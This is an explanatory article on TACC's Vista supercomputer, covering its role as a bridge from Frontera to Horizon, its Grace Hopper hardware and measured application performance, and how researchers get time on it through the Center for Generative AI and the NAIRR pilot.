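# Vista, the Grace Hopper supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center

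## Why Vista was built and what followed it

Vista is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence (AI) and scientific simulation at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), part of the University of Texas at Austin. It went into production in 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency for basic research, funded it as an interim machine between two larger TACC supercomputers: Frontera, which opened in 2019, and Horizon, which opened to its first users in November 2026.

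TACC dates from 2001 and serves researchers far beyond Texas. Its executive director, Dan Stanzione, reports about 20,000 servers, more than 200 staff and over 3,000 research projects a year from some 400 institutions (Stanzione (2026), in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*). In 2025 the centre had $90 million in federal funding and a base budget of $2.4 million from the university, so federal funding decisions quickly affect its computing systems. Much of what is publicly known about Vista comes from Stanzione or TACC's press office, so the praise in it is not independent.

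A supercomputer like Vista is a large set of separate servers connected by a very fast network. Each server is a node, the smallest unit a Vista user can reserve. Every node has at least one central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary programs. Some also have a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many arithmetic operations in parallel and handles most of the computation in AI training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a petaflop machine does 10^15 of them a second. A peak rating assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, instead uses the speed measured in the Linpack test, in which a machine solves a huge system of linear equations. The ratings in this section are for 64-bit numbers, the precision that much physical simulation needs. AI training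 usually uses 16 bits or fewer, and GPUs run many times faster at that precision.

CPUs also differ in their instruction set, the basic commands a chip can carry out. Intel and AMD make x86 chips, long the standard in servers. Arm is a rival family common in mobile phones. A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip. Someone has to recompile it and every library it depends on, and rewrite any part tuned by hand for the old processor.

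### An old machine and a late successor

In 2017, NSF set out to buy what it calls leadership-class computing in two steps. It would first fund a single machine, Frontera, and then a long-term facility around a much more capable one, according to *Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF)*, the chapter on Horizon in the agency's fiscal 2026 budget request. Frontera cost $60 million and opened with 8,008 main nodes, each with two Intel CPUs, and only a few hundred GPUs in all. NSF reported that it ranked fifth on the TOP500 in June 2019, at 23.5 petaflops. The university expected it to run for five years, according to UT News' *New Texas Supercomputer to Push the Frontiers of Science* (2018).

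The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computers, reported in early 2024 that TACC had expected Frontera's successor in 2021, but problems with Intel's product lines and then the pandemic delayed it. NSF's design reviews ran into 2023, and the construction award for Horizon's facility came only in July 2024. Frontera reached the end of its planned five years with its replacement barely begun and demand for GPUs rising.

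TACC announced Vista in November 2023 to cover the interval before Horizon. The press release, *Vista*, gave early 2024 for Vista's arrival and fiscal 2025 for Horizon's. Both dates slipped. TACC declared Vista in full production on September 4, 2024, and by then it expected Horizon in 2026. Vista had 600 GH nodes, each with one NVIDIA Grace CPU and one NVIDIA Hopper GPU, and 256 GG nodes, each with two Grace CPUs and no GPU.

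A supplement to the Frontera award, number 1818253, funded Vista. TACC's announcements gave no price, but *TACC Fires Up “Vista” Bridge To Future “Horizon” Supercomputer*, published in The Next Platform in September 2024, estimated it at about $12 million from the award's funding history. That is consistent with NSF's record, which lists $11,999,999 for the award in fiscal 2023, on top of the original $60 million and two smaller additions. None of the listed amounts is labeled as Vista's, but Stanzione wrote in a closing report of July 2025 that the project had most recently been used to set up the bridge system to Horizon.

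The $12 million may not have been the whole price. It works out at about $14,000 a node, which would also have to cover storage and the network. The university also presented the same 600 GPUs as the core of its new Center for Generative AI. *New Texas Center Will Create Generative AI Computing Cluster* (Levy, 2024) quotes the university's president on "our significant investment" in that centre but gives no sum. It is therefore plausible that the university helped pay for the hardware, but the size of any contribution is not public.

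### What the bridge was for

As a "bridge," Vista had two jobs. One was to add computing power, mostly for AI, while Frontera aged. On paper, it added a lot for the money. Vista's 600 GPUs have a peak rating of 40.8 petaflops when programs use their matrix units, about 5 percent more than The Next Platform gives for Frontera's roughly 16,000 CPUs. Vista's CPUs add only about 4 petaflops, roughly a tenth of Frontera's total. Research groups whose programs already ran on GPUs therefore gained a great deal, while groups with CPU-only programs gained a small pool of extra processors, with an instruction set they had probably never used.

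Many groups were in that second position. Stanzione told The Next Platform that 40 percent of the applications TACC was profiling for Horizon were in good shape for GPUs. He promised a substantial CPU section in Horizon for the other 60 percent, and planned to split the hardware money in roughly the same proportions.

Vista was also meant to let users move their software early. It was TACC's first system with Arm as its main processor. In 2023, before TACC had announced its choice of processors for Horizon, Stanzione said in TACC's magazine that Vista was where users would "get their first taste of what's to come on Horizon" (Salazar, in *Powering Discoveries*). In TACC's 2026 letter to users, *The Future of Frontera and Horizon*, he recommended trying Vista to anyone who had not yet prepared for Horizon, because the two would have very similar software: "anything that compiles and runs there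 should move trivially to Horizon."

Some of the heaviest users did prepare this way. TACC has worked for years with the teams behind 11 large scientific programs, which also serve as acceptance tests for Horizon, and those teams ran their code on Vista first. Feliciano Giustino's group in Austin spent three years moving EPW, a program that calculates how electrons interact with vibrations in a crystal, from CPUs to GPUs. EPW reached a 30-fold speed-up on Vista, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). The developers of NAMD, which simulates the motion of large biological molecules, got good results on up to 512 of Vista's nodes. TACC published the 30-fold figure without a baseline, so it is weak evidence about Vista's hardware. The EPW project is better evidence of how much work the move takes, even for a well-staffed team, and of why it was useful to have a machine to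 practise on two years before Horizon.

Early in 2026, TACC attached a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs to Vista. Blackwell is the NVIDIA generation that followed Hopper, and Horizon uses it, so teams could tune their programs for the new chips before Horizon was running.

Another reason Stanzione gave in the 2023 announcement was that staff and users would "gain experience with and insight into the three major architectural paths" open to Horizon. TACC already had Lonestar6, with AMD processors, and was about to open Stampede3, with Intel ones. Vista would be the NVIDIA and Arm machine. The Next Platform's writer suggested a commercial reason to Stanzione, that having some NVIDIA hardware would draw all three suppliers into a bidding war. Stanzione laughed, which the writer took for a yes.

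The comparison between suppliers was uneven. Lonestar6 represented AMD mainly through CPUs that TACC had installed in 2021. Stampede3 consisted mostly of Intel CPUs from several generations, with a few experimental Intel GPUs. Only Vista put hundreds of a supplier's GPUs into everyday use, so TACC could learn more from the three machines about processors and software than about whose GPUs to buy. NVIDIA won both parts of Horizon. In the August 2026 talk *Horizon*, Stanzione (2026) called Vista "instrumental" in porting software, making the final performance projections and validating the switch to Arm. The slides give no measurements to support this, though the choice of an all-Arm Horizon is consistent with it.

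### How the hand-over went

Vista had to serve as a bridge to Horizon for longer than TACC had planned, partly because of money. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 by $4.9 billion, or 56 percent. Stanzione told Axios' *Scoop* that May that Horizon's new building "could potentially just stay a shell". NSF's request for the same year still included $201 million for the Horizon project and left its total cost at $457 million, but TACC had to order hardware from suppliers without knowing whether it could pay them.

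TACC responded by closing some Frontera programmes to new applications. For allocations starting in September 2025, it closed two: Pathways, for teams still getting their code ready for a machine of that size, and Large-Scale Community Partnerships, for big groups spread over several institutions. The centre explained on its *Allocations* page that Frontera was over six years old and funding was uncertain, so it could not guarantee that either Frontera or Horizon would be available for a full year. It later closed the programme for the largest projects too. Throughout, it kept accepting applications for Vista and Stampede3, so Vista, the interim machine, became one of the few options still open to new projects.

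The doubt about Horizon then eased. By November 2025, officials were describing the project as "full steam ahead", according to Axios' *University of Texas beefs up supercomputing* (2025). Funding still came more slowly than NSF had requested. The Daily Texan (2026), the university's student newspaper, reported $72 million in funding for fiscal 2026, a little over a third of the request, and $247 million received so far.

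Frontera meanwhile was wearing out. One of its file systems failed so often that TACC retired it in December 2025, according to the *Frontera User Guide*. TACC had expected to shut down the whole machine around the end of May 2026, but extended the date to September 30 on a "best effort" basis, warning that it could no longer get some replacement parts. It later set October 15 as the last day for submitting jobs. The notice in TACC's *User Updates* omits the year, but in it TACC thanks users for seven years of science on a machine that opened in 2019, so the year is 2026. Users have four months from the closure to retrieve their files.

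Horizon's opening was also delayed repeatedly. TACC first planned to start production in spring 2026. In May, with about half of the GPU racks running, Schopf (2026) expected the first public use around July. A later version of TACC's *Horizon* page gave autumn as the date. Stanzione explained some of the causes in an August talk. Fitting 28 cooling doors to the racks took ten weeks, and the centre rented chillers to cover for missing parts. The price of the memory for Horizon's CPU section rose from $9.5 million to $95 million in eight months, because the big technology companies were buying the same components in far greater quantities.

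Horizon opened to early users in November 2026 with 4,000 GPUs on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell platform. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that it reached 132 petaflops on Linpack and ranked 24th on the TOP500. That made it the fastest academic machine in the United States. In June, the fastest had been a Texas A&M University computer ranked 66th. Horizon's CPU section is due in early 2027 and will use NVIDIA's Vera, the Arm processor that follows Grace. TACC's published plans give between 8,000 and 9,500 Vera processors.

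The table compares the three machines. Its peak figures for Frontera and Vista come from The Next Platform, and those for Horizon come from Yarbrough.

| | Frontera | Vista | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 2019 to October 2026 | since summer 2024 | early users since November 2026 |
| Main CPU | Intel (x86) | NVIDIA Grace (Arm) | NVIDIA Grace and Vera (Arm) |
| GPUs | a few hundred | 600 Hopper, plus 72 Blackwell added in 2026 | 4,000 Blackwell |
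| Peak, 64-bit | 39 petaflops | 45 petaflops as built | 140 petaflops now, 180 projected with CPUs |
| NSF funding | $60 million at the outset | about $12 million | $457 million for the whole facility |

TACC has long promised that Horizon would be ten times as fast as Frontera for simulation applications. The raw ratings no longer show a tenfold gain. Horizon's Linpack result is between five and six times Frontera's, and its projected peak has fallen from 400 petaflops in early plans to 300 in late 2025 and 180 now. TACC's method for measuring application performance, as The Next Platform described it, combines changes in running time, problem size, the share of the machine a job needs and the physics it includes, and averages the results over many programs. A tenfold gain on that measure is possible with a smaller gain in peak speed, but it will vary a lot from one program to the next.

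The hand-over worked for people with GPU programs. Vista stayed open throughout and had run 697,000 jobs by the first half of 2026, and Horizon now offers them far more of the same kind of hardware. The hand-over has been harder for CPU users, whom Stanzione warned of "some gap". Until the Vera processors arrive, they have Stampede3, Lonestar6 and Vista's 256 GG nodes. These machines already had other users, and their combined peak is roughly 15 petaflops, compared with Frontera's 39.

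TACC has not announced a retirement date for Vista. In his letter on the end of Frontera, Stanzione wrote only that Vista "will keep operating as well", and TACC scheduled a day of routine maintenance on it for December 1, 2026.

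## How the machine is put together

Vista has 856 compute nodes in 23 air-cooled racks at TACC's data centre on the university campus. Gigabyte made the nodes, and Dell assembled the system. Seven in ten of the nodes are Grace Hopper (GH) nodes, and Vista differs from an ordinary GPU cluster mainly in how these nodes join a CPU to a GPU.

### The GH node

Each GH node contains one NVIDIA GH200 Grace Hopper superchip, a module that holds a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU. Grace has 72 Arm cores and 120 gigabytes (GB) of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory similar to a laptop's. Hopper has 96 GB of HBM3, or high-bandwidth memory, next to the processor. The HBM can deliver about 4,000 GB a second and the LPDDR at most 500. GPUs can often process data faster than memory delivers it, so programs usually run best with their data in HBM.

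In an ordinary server, the GPU sits on a card in a PCIe slot, the standard socket for add-in hardware. A fifth-generation slot carries 64 GB a second in each direction. The GH200 instead connects its CPU and GPU with NVLink-C2C ("chip-to-chip"), which carries 450 GB a second each way, seven times as much. Filling Hopper's 96 GB from CPU memory would take at least 1.5 seconds through the slot and about 0.2 seconds through NVLink-C2C. In *Characteristic Science Applications*, Ruhela (2025), TACC's manager of software tools, writes that the GH200 is also a third faster in 64-bit arithmetic than the PCIe version of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and has twice the memory bandwidth.

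TACC chose modules with 120 GB of CPU memory, a quarter of the 480 GB that Grace supports, but the smaller memory is faster. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture*, by TACC staff members Li, Wang and Liu (2025), reports that its bandwidth is about 30 percent higher than that of the 480 GB version.

### What shared addressing changes

On an ordinary GPU server, the CPU and GPU have separate memories and separate page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. The programmer traditionally reserves GPU memory for a second copy of the data, copies the input there, runs the calculation and copies the result back. NVIDIA later automated some of this, so that when the GPU needs data that is not in its memory, the driver moves the whole page containing it. A page is a block of many thousands of bytes, and the driver moves all of it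 even if the program uses only one number.

On a GH200, the CPU and GPU share one page table. Either can read or write any address, and the hardware can fetch 64 bytes at a time without moving the page. The hardware also keeps their caches consistent, so neither keeps using a value that the other has changed. A programmer can therefore pass existing CPU data directly to the GPU. The GPU can also work on data too big for its own 96 GB, with the rest in the CPU's LPDDR memory.

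The two memories still differ greatly in speed. Li and colleagues measured this on Vista with STREAM, a test that reads and writes long arrays. The results are in GB a second:

| | CPU's LPDDR | GPU's HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Access by the CPU | 418 to 446 | 142 to 146 |
| Access by the GPU | 465 to 475 | 3,365 to 3,680 |

The GPU can read the CPU's memory at close to that memory's full speed, but this is only about an eighth of the speed of the GPU's own HBM. When the CPU accesses the GPU's memory, it gets less than a third of the link's capacity.

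In *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues measured how the placement of data in memory affects the speed of a real calculation. They multiplied pairs of 4 GB matrices on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with the same 96 GB version of the chip. With 16-bit numbers and both matrices in HBM, the GPU reached 612 teraflops (trillion operations a second). With one matrix in CPU memory it fell below 60, and with both there it reached 36. A program that ignores placement can therefore produce correct results but run at a seventeenth of the possible speed.

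To prevent this, Hopper counts how often the GPU accesses CPU memory and moves heavily used pages to HBM. Li and colleagues found this mechanism unreliable. When they repeatedly ran a multiplication involving three 3.2 GB matrices, it moved only one. In another test, it moved a 24 MB matrix but left behind a 1.8 GB matrix that the GPU kept reading. Shared addressing makes it much easier to get a program running on the GPU, but Li and colleagues concluded that developers still have to manage data placement themselves to make it fast, much as on older GPUs.

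### Why there are CPU-only nodes

The two Grace CPUs in a GG node have 144 cores and about 240 GB of LPDDR memory. Their peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic is 7.1 teraflops, about a fifth of the Hopper GPU's. TACC intended these nodes for "conventional applications", which in practice means programs that nobody has moved to GPUs. On a GH node, such a program would leave the GPU idle and have only half as many cores. TACC charges one service unit for an hour on a GH node and 0.33 for an hour on a GG node, so the charge per CPU core is six times as high on a GH node.

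AI projects also have work that needs no GPU. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026), a paper on a method of generating data with neural networks, used GH nodes to train its models and Vista's 144-core CPU nodes for data preparation and plotting.

TACC announced in 2023 that it planned to put Grace Hopper chips in "a little more than half" of Vista's nodes, but they ended up in 70 percent. University money may explain the change. According to Ruhela, the supplement to the Frontera award paid for half of Vista, and AI initiatives at the university paid for the other half. If the supplement was the roughly $12 million in NSF's records, Vista cost about $24 million, or $28,000 a node.

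### Network and storage

Vista's nodes exchange data over InfiniBand, a fast network designed for clusters. Each GH node has a connection of 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, and each GG node has one of 200 gigabits a second. The GH connection is a ninth as fast as NVLink-C2C and an eightieth as fast as HBM, so a program that runs on many nodes has to keep most of its data traffic inside each node.

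The network is a two-level fat tree, a layout that keeps as much capacity between racks as within them. The nodes in each rack connect to the rack's own switch, which connects to 16 core switches. According to TACC's *Vista User Guide*, a GH rack has 32 nodes and 32 uplinks of the same speed as the nodes' own connections. A GG rack has 64 nodes at half the speed and a matching number of uplinks. In principle, every node can therefore send data to another rack at full speed at the same time. Some programs depend on this, such as the turbulence code in *GPU-enabled extreme scale turbulence simulations*, which its developers moved to Vista from the Frontier supercomputer. The code uses three-dimensional Fourier transforms, in which every node needs data from every other.

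Europe's largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has four of the same superchips in each node, with direct links between the GPUs that carry 300 GB a second per pair, counting both directions, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Each superchip has a network connection of 200 gigabits a second, half the speed of Vista's. On Vista, all traffic between GPUs has to use the network, which matters most for training large AI models.

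Vista's main storage is an all-flash system from VAST Data. Flash has no moving parts, so it handles large numbers of small files better than hard disks do. Vista has 15 petabytes of a 30-petabyte pool that it shares with Stampede3, and about 10 of the 15 are scratch, the working area for running jobs. Published capacities range from 10 to 30 petabytes because they count different parts of this storage. Scratch has no quota, but TACC doesn't back it up and may delete any file that nobody has accessed for ten days. Users also get 23 GB of backed-up home space and up to a terabyte on an older file system that most TACC machines share. A data set of many terabytes fits only in scratch, so its owner needs a permanent copy elsewhere.

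### Peak speed and conflicting specifications

Each Hopper GPU has a peak of 34 teraflops in the 64-bit format, FP64, so 600 of them have a combined peak of 20.4 petaflops. In the 16-bit format, FP16, each GPU has a peak of 990 teraflops, and the combined peak is 594 petaflops, or about 0.59 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second).

The 990 teraflops are for FP16 numbers, which hold about three significant digits, and the 34 teraflops are for FP64 numbers, which hold about 16. Neural networks tolerate the coarser rounding of FP16, but a physical simulation that adds tiny changes over millions of steps may lose those changes altogether. The 990 teraflops also apply only to matrix multiplication, which Hopper does in special circuits called tensor cores. The 34 teraflops come from general units that can do any arithmetic. Tensor cores can also multiply 64-bit matrices at 67 teraflops,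 which is the basis of the roughly 40 petaflops in the comparison with Frontera.

Even matrix multiplication falls short of these peaks. Khalilov and colleagues measured 612 teraflops in FP16 on Alps, 62 percent of the rating. Their best FP64 result was 58 teraflops, 87 percent of the tensor-core rating.

Vista's GPU is an H100, as TACC's system page lists it, although TACC's user guide calls it an H200. NVIDIA made the GH200 in two versions, one with 96 GB of HBM3 and a later one with 144 GB of HBM3e, the newer memory used in the H200. Vista has the 96 GB version. The user guide also gives 1,979 teraflops for FP16, but the system page gives that figure for FP8, an 8-bit format, and 990 for FP16, in line with the 989 that NVIDIA advertises for the H100. Some research papers, including *Walk fast but be careful*, repeat the H200 label, which overstates the hardware.

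Sources also differ on the number of nodes. Nineteen GH racks of 32 would hold 608 nodes, but TACC consistently gives 600. The other eight places may be empty or have other uses. The user guide's sample printout from the job scheduler lists 596 GH nodes and 251 GG nodes. Stanzione gives 260 GG nodes instead of 256, possibly because he included the login nodes, which use the same hardware. Data Center Dynamics' *TACC's Vista supercomputer in full production and available for use* reports 72 GH and 144 GG nodes, but those are the core counts per node.

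### How scientific programs perform

TACC staff tested the CPU nodes first. In *Performance Analysis of Scientific Applications on an NVIDIA Grace System*, Ruhela, Cazes and colleagues (2024) compared the performance of important applications on GG nodes and on the centre's Intel and AMD processors. According to the user guide, a GG node is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an older type of Intel node in Stampede3, because it has more cores and faster memory. Horizon's CPU nodes should be faster still. *NVIDIA Vera* (2026) compares processors on six scientific applications. Vera, Grace's successor, has the largest average speed-up over Grace of the processors tested, although Intel's Granite Rapids is fastest in two programs that depend mainly on arithmetic speed.

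Most research groups considering the GH nodes need to know how much a CPU program gains from the GPU and how much work it takes to adapt the program. Li and colleagues built a tool that lets programs use the GPU without any changes to their code. Many scientific programs do their matrix calculations through BLAS, a standard library. The tool intercepts calls to BLAS while the program runs and sends the large ones to the GPU. It moves each matrix to HBM when the GPU first uses it and leaves it there.

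A test of the automatic tool used MuST, which calculates the electronic structure of materials, to model an alloy of 5,600 atoms. On 50 GG nodes the calculation took 2,318 seconds. On 50 GH nodes it took 1,685 seconds with the GPU version that MuST's developers had written by hand, and 824 seconds with the automatic tool. When the tool instead copied the matrices back and forth for every call, the time rose to 1,098 seconds, 292 of them spent on copying. Leaving the data in HBM cut the copying time to about five seconds, because the program used each matrix 780 times on average.

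PARSEC, a similar program with long, narrow matrices, gained less. On one node its running time fell from 415 seconds on the CPUs alone to 220 seconds with the tool. With repeated copying it took 426 seconds, even over a link seven times as fast as PCIe. Both programs spend more than half their time in BLAS, and a program that rarely multiplies matrices would gain little from the tool.

*GPU-acceleration of the Discontinuous Galerkin Shallow Water Equations Model (DG-SWEM) with OpenACC* (Wichitrnithed, Valseth and colleagues, 2025) describes changes made by hand to DG-SWEM, the team's program for simulating coastal flooding from hurricanes. The team marked the loops that the GPU should run and let shared addressing handle most of the data movement, which added only 147 lines to a program of 48,674. Their test simulated 2.4 hours of Hurricane Harvey on a mesh of 6.7 million triangles, using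 32-bit numbers. One GH node was about four times as fast as one GG node, but eight GH nodes were only 2.55 times as fast as eight GG nodes, partly because shared addressing sent messages between GPUs on different nodes through CPU memory.

The program also ran far below the GPU's peak speed. The fastest of its main routines reached 1.9 teraflops, compared with Hopper's 32-bit rating of 67. That routine does fewer than two operations for each byte it reads or writes, so even at HBM's full speed it could reach only about 7 teraflops.

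TACC charges three times as much for a GH node, so a program has to run about three times as fast on one to cost users no more. The table applies both rates to the published times.

| Program | Nodes of each type | Speed on GH relative to GG | Charge on GH relative to GG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-SWEM | 1 | about 4 | 0.8 |
| DG-SWEM | 8 | 2.55 | 1.2 |
| MuST, automatic tool | 25 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| MuST, automatic tool | 150 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
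| PARSEC, automatic tool | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Only DG-SWEM on a single node has a clearly lower charge on the GPU. The others finish sooner on the GPU, but their charge is the same or higher. The GH nodes compare better on electricity use, since they draw only about twice as much power as GG nodes under full load.

Programs that already used GPUs, such as the molecular simulation program NAMD, can also run into trouble on Vista. In *Analyzing NAMD Performance on TACC Vista* (Bohm, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), NAMD's developers and TACC staff traced a delay to one step in calculating long-range electrical forces. The developers had designed that step for an older supercomputer with effectively eight CPU cores per node. On Vista, 72 cores have to take turns on one GPU. The team reduced the delay with an NVIDIA feature that lets several processes use the GPU at once, and they ran a model cell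 of about a billion atoms. A full fix would mean rewriting the step to run entirely on the GPU, which they expect to take developers substantial time.

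## How researchers get time on Vista

Academic researchers apply for time on Vista rather than buying it. A panel decides how many service units (SUs) to grant each project for a fixed period, and this grant is called an allocation. As the project's jobs run, TACC deducts SUs equal to the number of nodes times the hours times the rate for that type of node. The rate for GH nodes is 1 SU per hour, so a job that occupies 16 of them for 10 hours uses 160 SUs. The allocation expires at the end of the period even if the project has SUs left.

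Every project has a single principal investigator (PI), who submits the application, adds the other users and is responsible for their conduct. TACC can cancel a project's allocation if its users break TACC's rules. Faculty, research staff and postdoctoral researchers at US institutions can be PIs. Students have to ask an adviser to apply.

Researchers at institutions outside the US cannot lead a project, although a US-based PI may invite them to join one. Most outside applications for Vista go through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a federal programme that gives US researchers free computing for AI and has a stricter rule. Every user must work through an organisation physically based in the US, though most of the pilot's systems do not require citizenship, according to the training slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). A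 researcher abroad would therefore probably need an invitation from a PI at the University of Texas.

### Two routes, both for AI

When Vista went into production, TACC announced that researchers would get time on it through the Frontera project and the NAIRR pilot. According to TACC's allocations page, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and other UT System universities now apply to the Center for Generative AI (CGAI) in Austin, and everyone else applies to NAIRR. That page doesn't list the Frontera route, although TACC's description of Vista still does. TACC has not explained the change, but it had begun closing Frontera's programmes to new applicants in 2025.

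Both remaining routes are for AI. CGAI offers its time for "AI workloads," and a NAIRR project must have an AI component. A group that wants only to run a conventional simulation on the GG nodes, or to practise for Horizon, has no obvious way to apply. This makes Vista less useful as a bridge for the CPU users who lost Frontera. TACC gave time on Vista to the teams behind Horizon's test programs, so it may make other exceptions, but it does not advertise any. Companies normally apply for TACC systems through STAR, the centre's programme for industry, but TACC does not specify whether that includes Vista.

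The table lists the main grants. The CGAI terms come from the Center for Generative AI's *Call for Proposals for Vista GPU Resources*, and the NAIRR terms come from the training slides and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Grant | Size | Time to use it | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAI Tier 1a, standard | up to 5,000 SUs | 3 months | 2 pages |
| CGAI Tier 1b, exploratory | up to 1,000 SUs | 6 months | 2 pages |
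| CGAI Tier 2, large | over 5,000 SUs, no stated maximum | 3 months | 3 pages, with results from smaller trials |
| NAIRR start-up | capped, on one system | up to 3 months | online form and an optional page |
| NAIRR research | no fixed maximum | up to 12 months | 3 pages |

### Grants from CGAI

The Center for Generative AI began taking proposals in September 2024 and reviews them roughly once a month, or sooner if a project is urgent. Each principal investigator can have up to two active projects. An investigator with service units left over when a project ends can ask for three more months, but has to explain why the project used so few.

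A full Tier 1a grant is enough to run a little more than two GPUs around the clock for its three months. A Tier 1b grant averages about five and a half GPU-hours a day. Both are small shares of Vista, whose 600 GPUs could in theory support about 260 full Tier 1a grants at once. Tier 2 is for teams that have already made their method work at a smaller scale. Applicants must describe those earlier studies and submit a budget.

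The centre's scientific board judges proposals on technical merit, feasibility and potential impact. Feasibility mostly means that the team can start at once. Applicants are asked in the call where their models and data sets can be downloaded, because a team that spends two months assembling its data has lost most of a three-month grant.

Proposals must fall mainly into one of four fields: vision, language, bio or health. AI safety is not on the list, so a safety project has to fit one of these fields. A study of how a language model represents false statements would fit under language, and a test of whether small changes to an image can fool a medical classifier would fit under vision or health. Work on agents that learn in simulated worlds is harder to place, although *UT Austin Becomes an AI Research Powerhouse with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Davidson, 2025) includes reinforcement learning,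 in which a model learns by trial and error, among the subjects of the centre's projects.

The board gives no preference to safety work, but its emphasis on readiness suits researchers who study models with published weights, since they can download everything they need. Vista is of little use to a team that only wants to query a commercial model over the internet. NAIRR is a better choice for that team because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its partners, contribute access to their models.

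### The NAIRR pilot

NSF and other federal agencies launched the NAIRR pilot on January 24, 2024. CDO Magazine reported that it grew out of President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A task force had been planning a national resource since 2020, however. The pilot was meant to pool federally funded supercomputers with contributions from companies and let academics apply for all of them in one place. TACC supplied Frontera and Lonestar6 to the first group of systems. Vista joined later because it was not yet running.

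The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI," such as testing and validating AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them against adversarial attacks, and ensuring that they obey "safety guarantees." The first 35 projects included studies of language model safety and security. Projects had to finish within six months, which the pilot extended to twelve when it opened a wider call in May 2024, according to *NAIRR Program*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page for applicants.

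Safety has since become a smaller part of the programme. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists six focus areas for the pilot as of September 2025. The first combines AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust." The others cover automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and education. A safety researcher still has a more direct claim to NAIRR time than to CGAI time, because safety is one of the NAIRR pilot's stated aims. The projects highlighted in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) include a University of Washington study of how to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

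The pilot offers four types of project. Research projects are the original and most general type. Educational projects give a class access to selected systems. Start-up projects let a team learn a system and measure how much time its real work will need. In deep partnerships, researchers work closely with a company on terms that vary by company.

At least two reviewers read each research project proposal, in a roughly monthly cycle. They consider how well it fits the focus areas, whether the team is ready and experienced enough, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team needs the resources and has justified the amount. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to systems. It can change the amount or the system, so an applicant who asks for Vista may get a different machine. Decisions take up to three months, and setting up access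 takes another one to three weeks. Start-up requests take about two weeks. Successful applicants must report on their progress and make their results public.

Reviewers often reject proposals for weak arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop show one request for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6 that cites several earlier experiments but never connects them to the total. A better example starts from a measurement that training the model once takes about 500 GPU-hours on A100s, the NVIDIA generation before Hopper. The team plans 200 training runs, with half the work on GPUs and half on another type of chip, so it asks for 50,000 GPU-hours. It also reports that Hopper GPUs run the training about twice as fast, so the GPU work would need roughly 25,000 SUs on Vista, five times the Tier 1a limit.

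No figure for a typical award on Vista appears to have been published. TACC's table of request limits omits the machine, and NAIRR has no fixed maximum, although its website lists the resources each project received. Antypas reported that the largest computing awards in the pilot's first year involved industry and the Department of Energy, which suggests they were not on Vista. By April 2025, the pilot had approved 350 projects out of more than 600 requests. Some of the remaining requests may still have been under review, so the approval rate among decided requests could have been higher.

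Vista is the largest source of recent NVIDIA GPUs among the pilot's federally supported systems. Michael and Middelkoop's list from September 2025 has 1,360 Hopper GPUs on five systems:

| System | Operator | Hopper GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | TACC | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
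| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |

Vista's share is 45 percent, and would be almost the same with TACC's usual count of 600 GPUs. The list overstates what NAIRR projects can use, because it counts all of Vista's GPUs even though CGAI gives some of the time on them to University of Texas researchers. When Dahan and colleagues gave the same numbers in January 2026, NVIDIA's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services had paused their contributions, which made the public machines more important to the programme.

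The pilot was due to end that month, according to GovExec (2026), but it continued, and NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* that the agency awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with TACC as its partner. The new centre will run the application portal, support users and coordinate the providers. The award is for services and staff, so it will make the existing machines easier to use without adding GPUs. Bruch says the pilot has reached about 900 research teams and educators, while NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

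### Whose GPUs are they?

The University of Texas announced CGAI on January 25, 2024, the day after the NAIRR pilot began. In the announcement, Levy presented Vista's GPUs as CGAI's own cluster, which TACC would "host and support," and did not mention that NSF was paying for any of it. However, TACC's user guide names only NSF as Vista's funder, and TACC presents Vista as a system for the whole open science community.

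Both descriptions have some basis if, as Ruhela wrote, NSF and the university each paid for half. Stanzione had also mentioned both funders in TACC's announcement about the NAIRR pilot, promising future AI systems from "the NSF and UT Austin's investments in AI." If GPU time were split the same way as the funding, NSF and the university would each have the equivalent of 300 GPUs, or about 2.6 million GPU-hours a year.

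Neither TACC nor the university appears to have published how they divide Vista's time. Stanzione lists the programmes that give access to TACC's systems but doesn't give their shares. According to Davidson's article, CGAI had 25 projects in January 2025. If each had held a full Tier 1a grant, they would have used less than a tenth of Vista's GPU time over three months. A few Tier 2 grants could have raised that share considerably, but the centre has not released their sizes. Without those figures, an outside applicant cannot tell how much of Vista is open to NAIRR projects.

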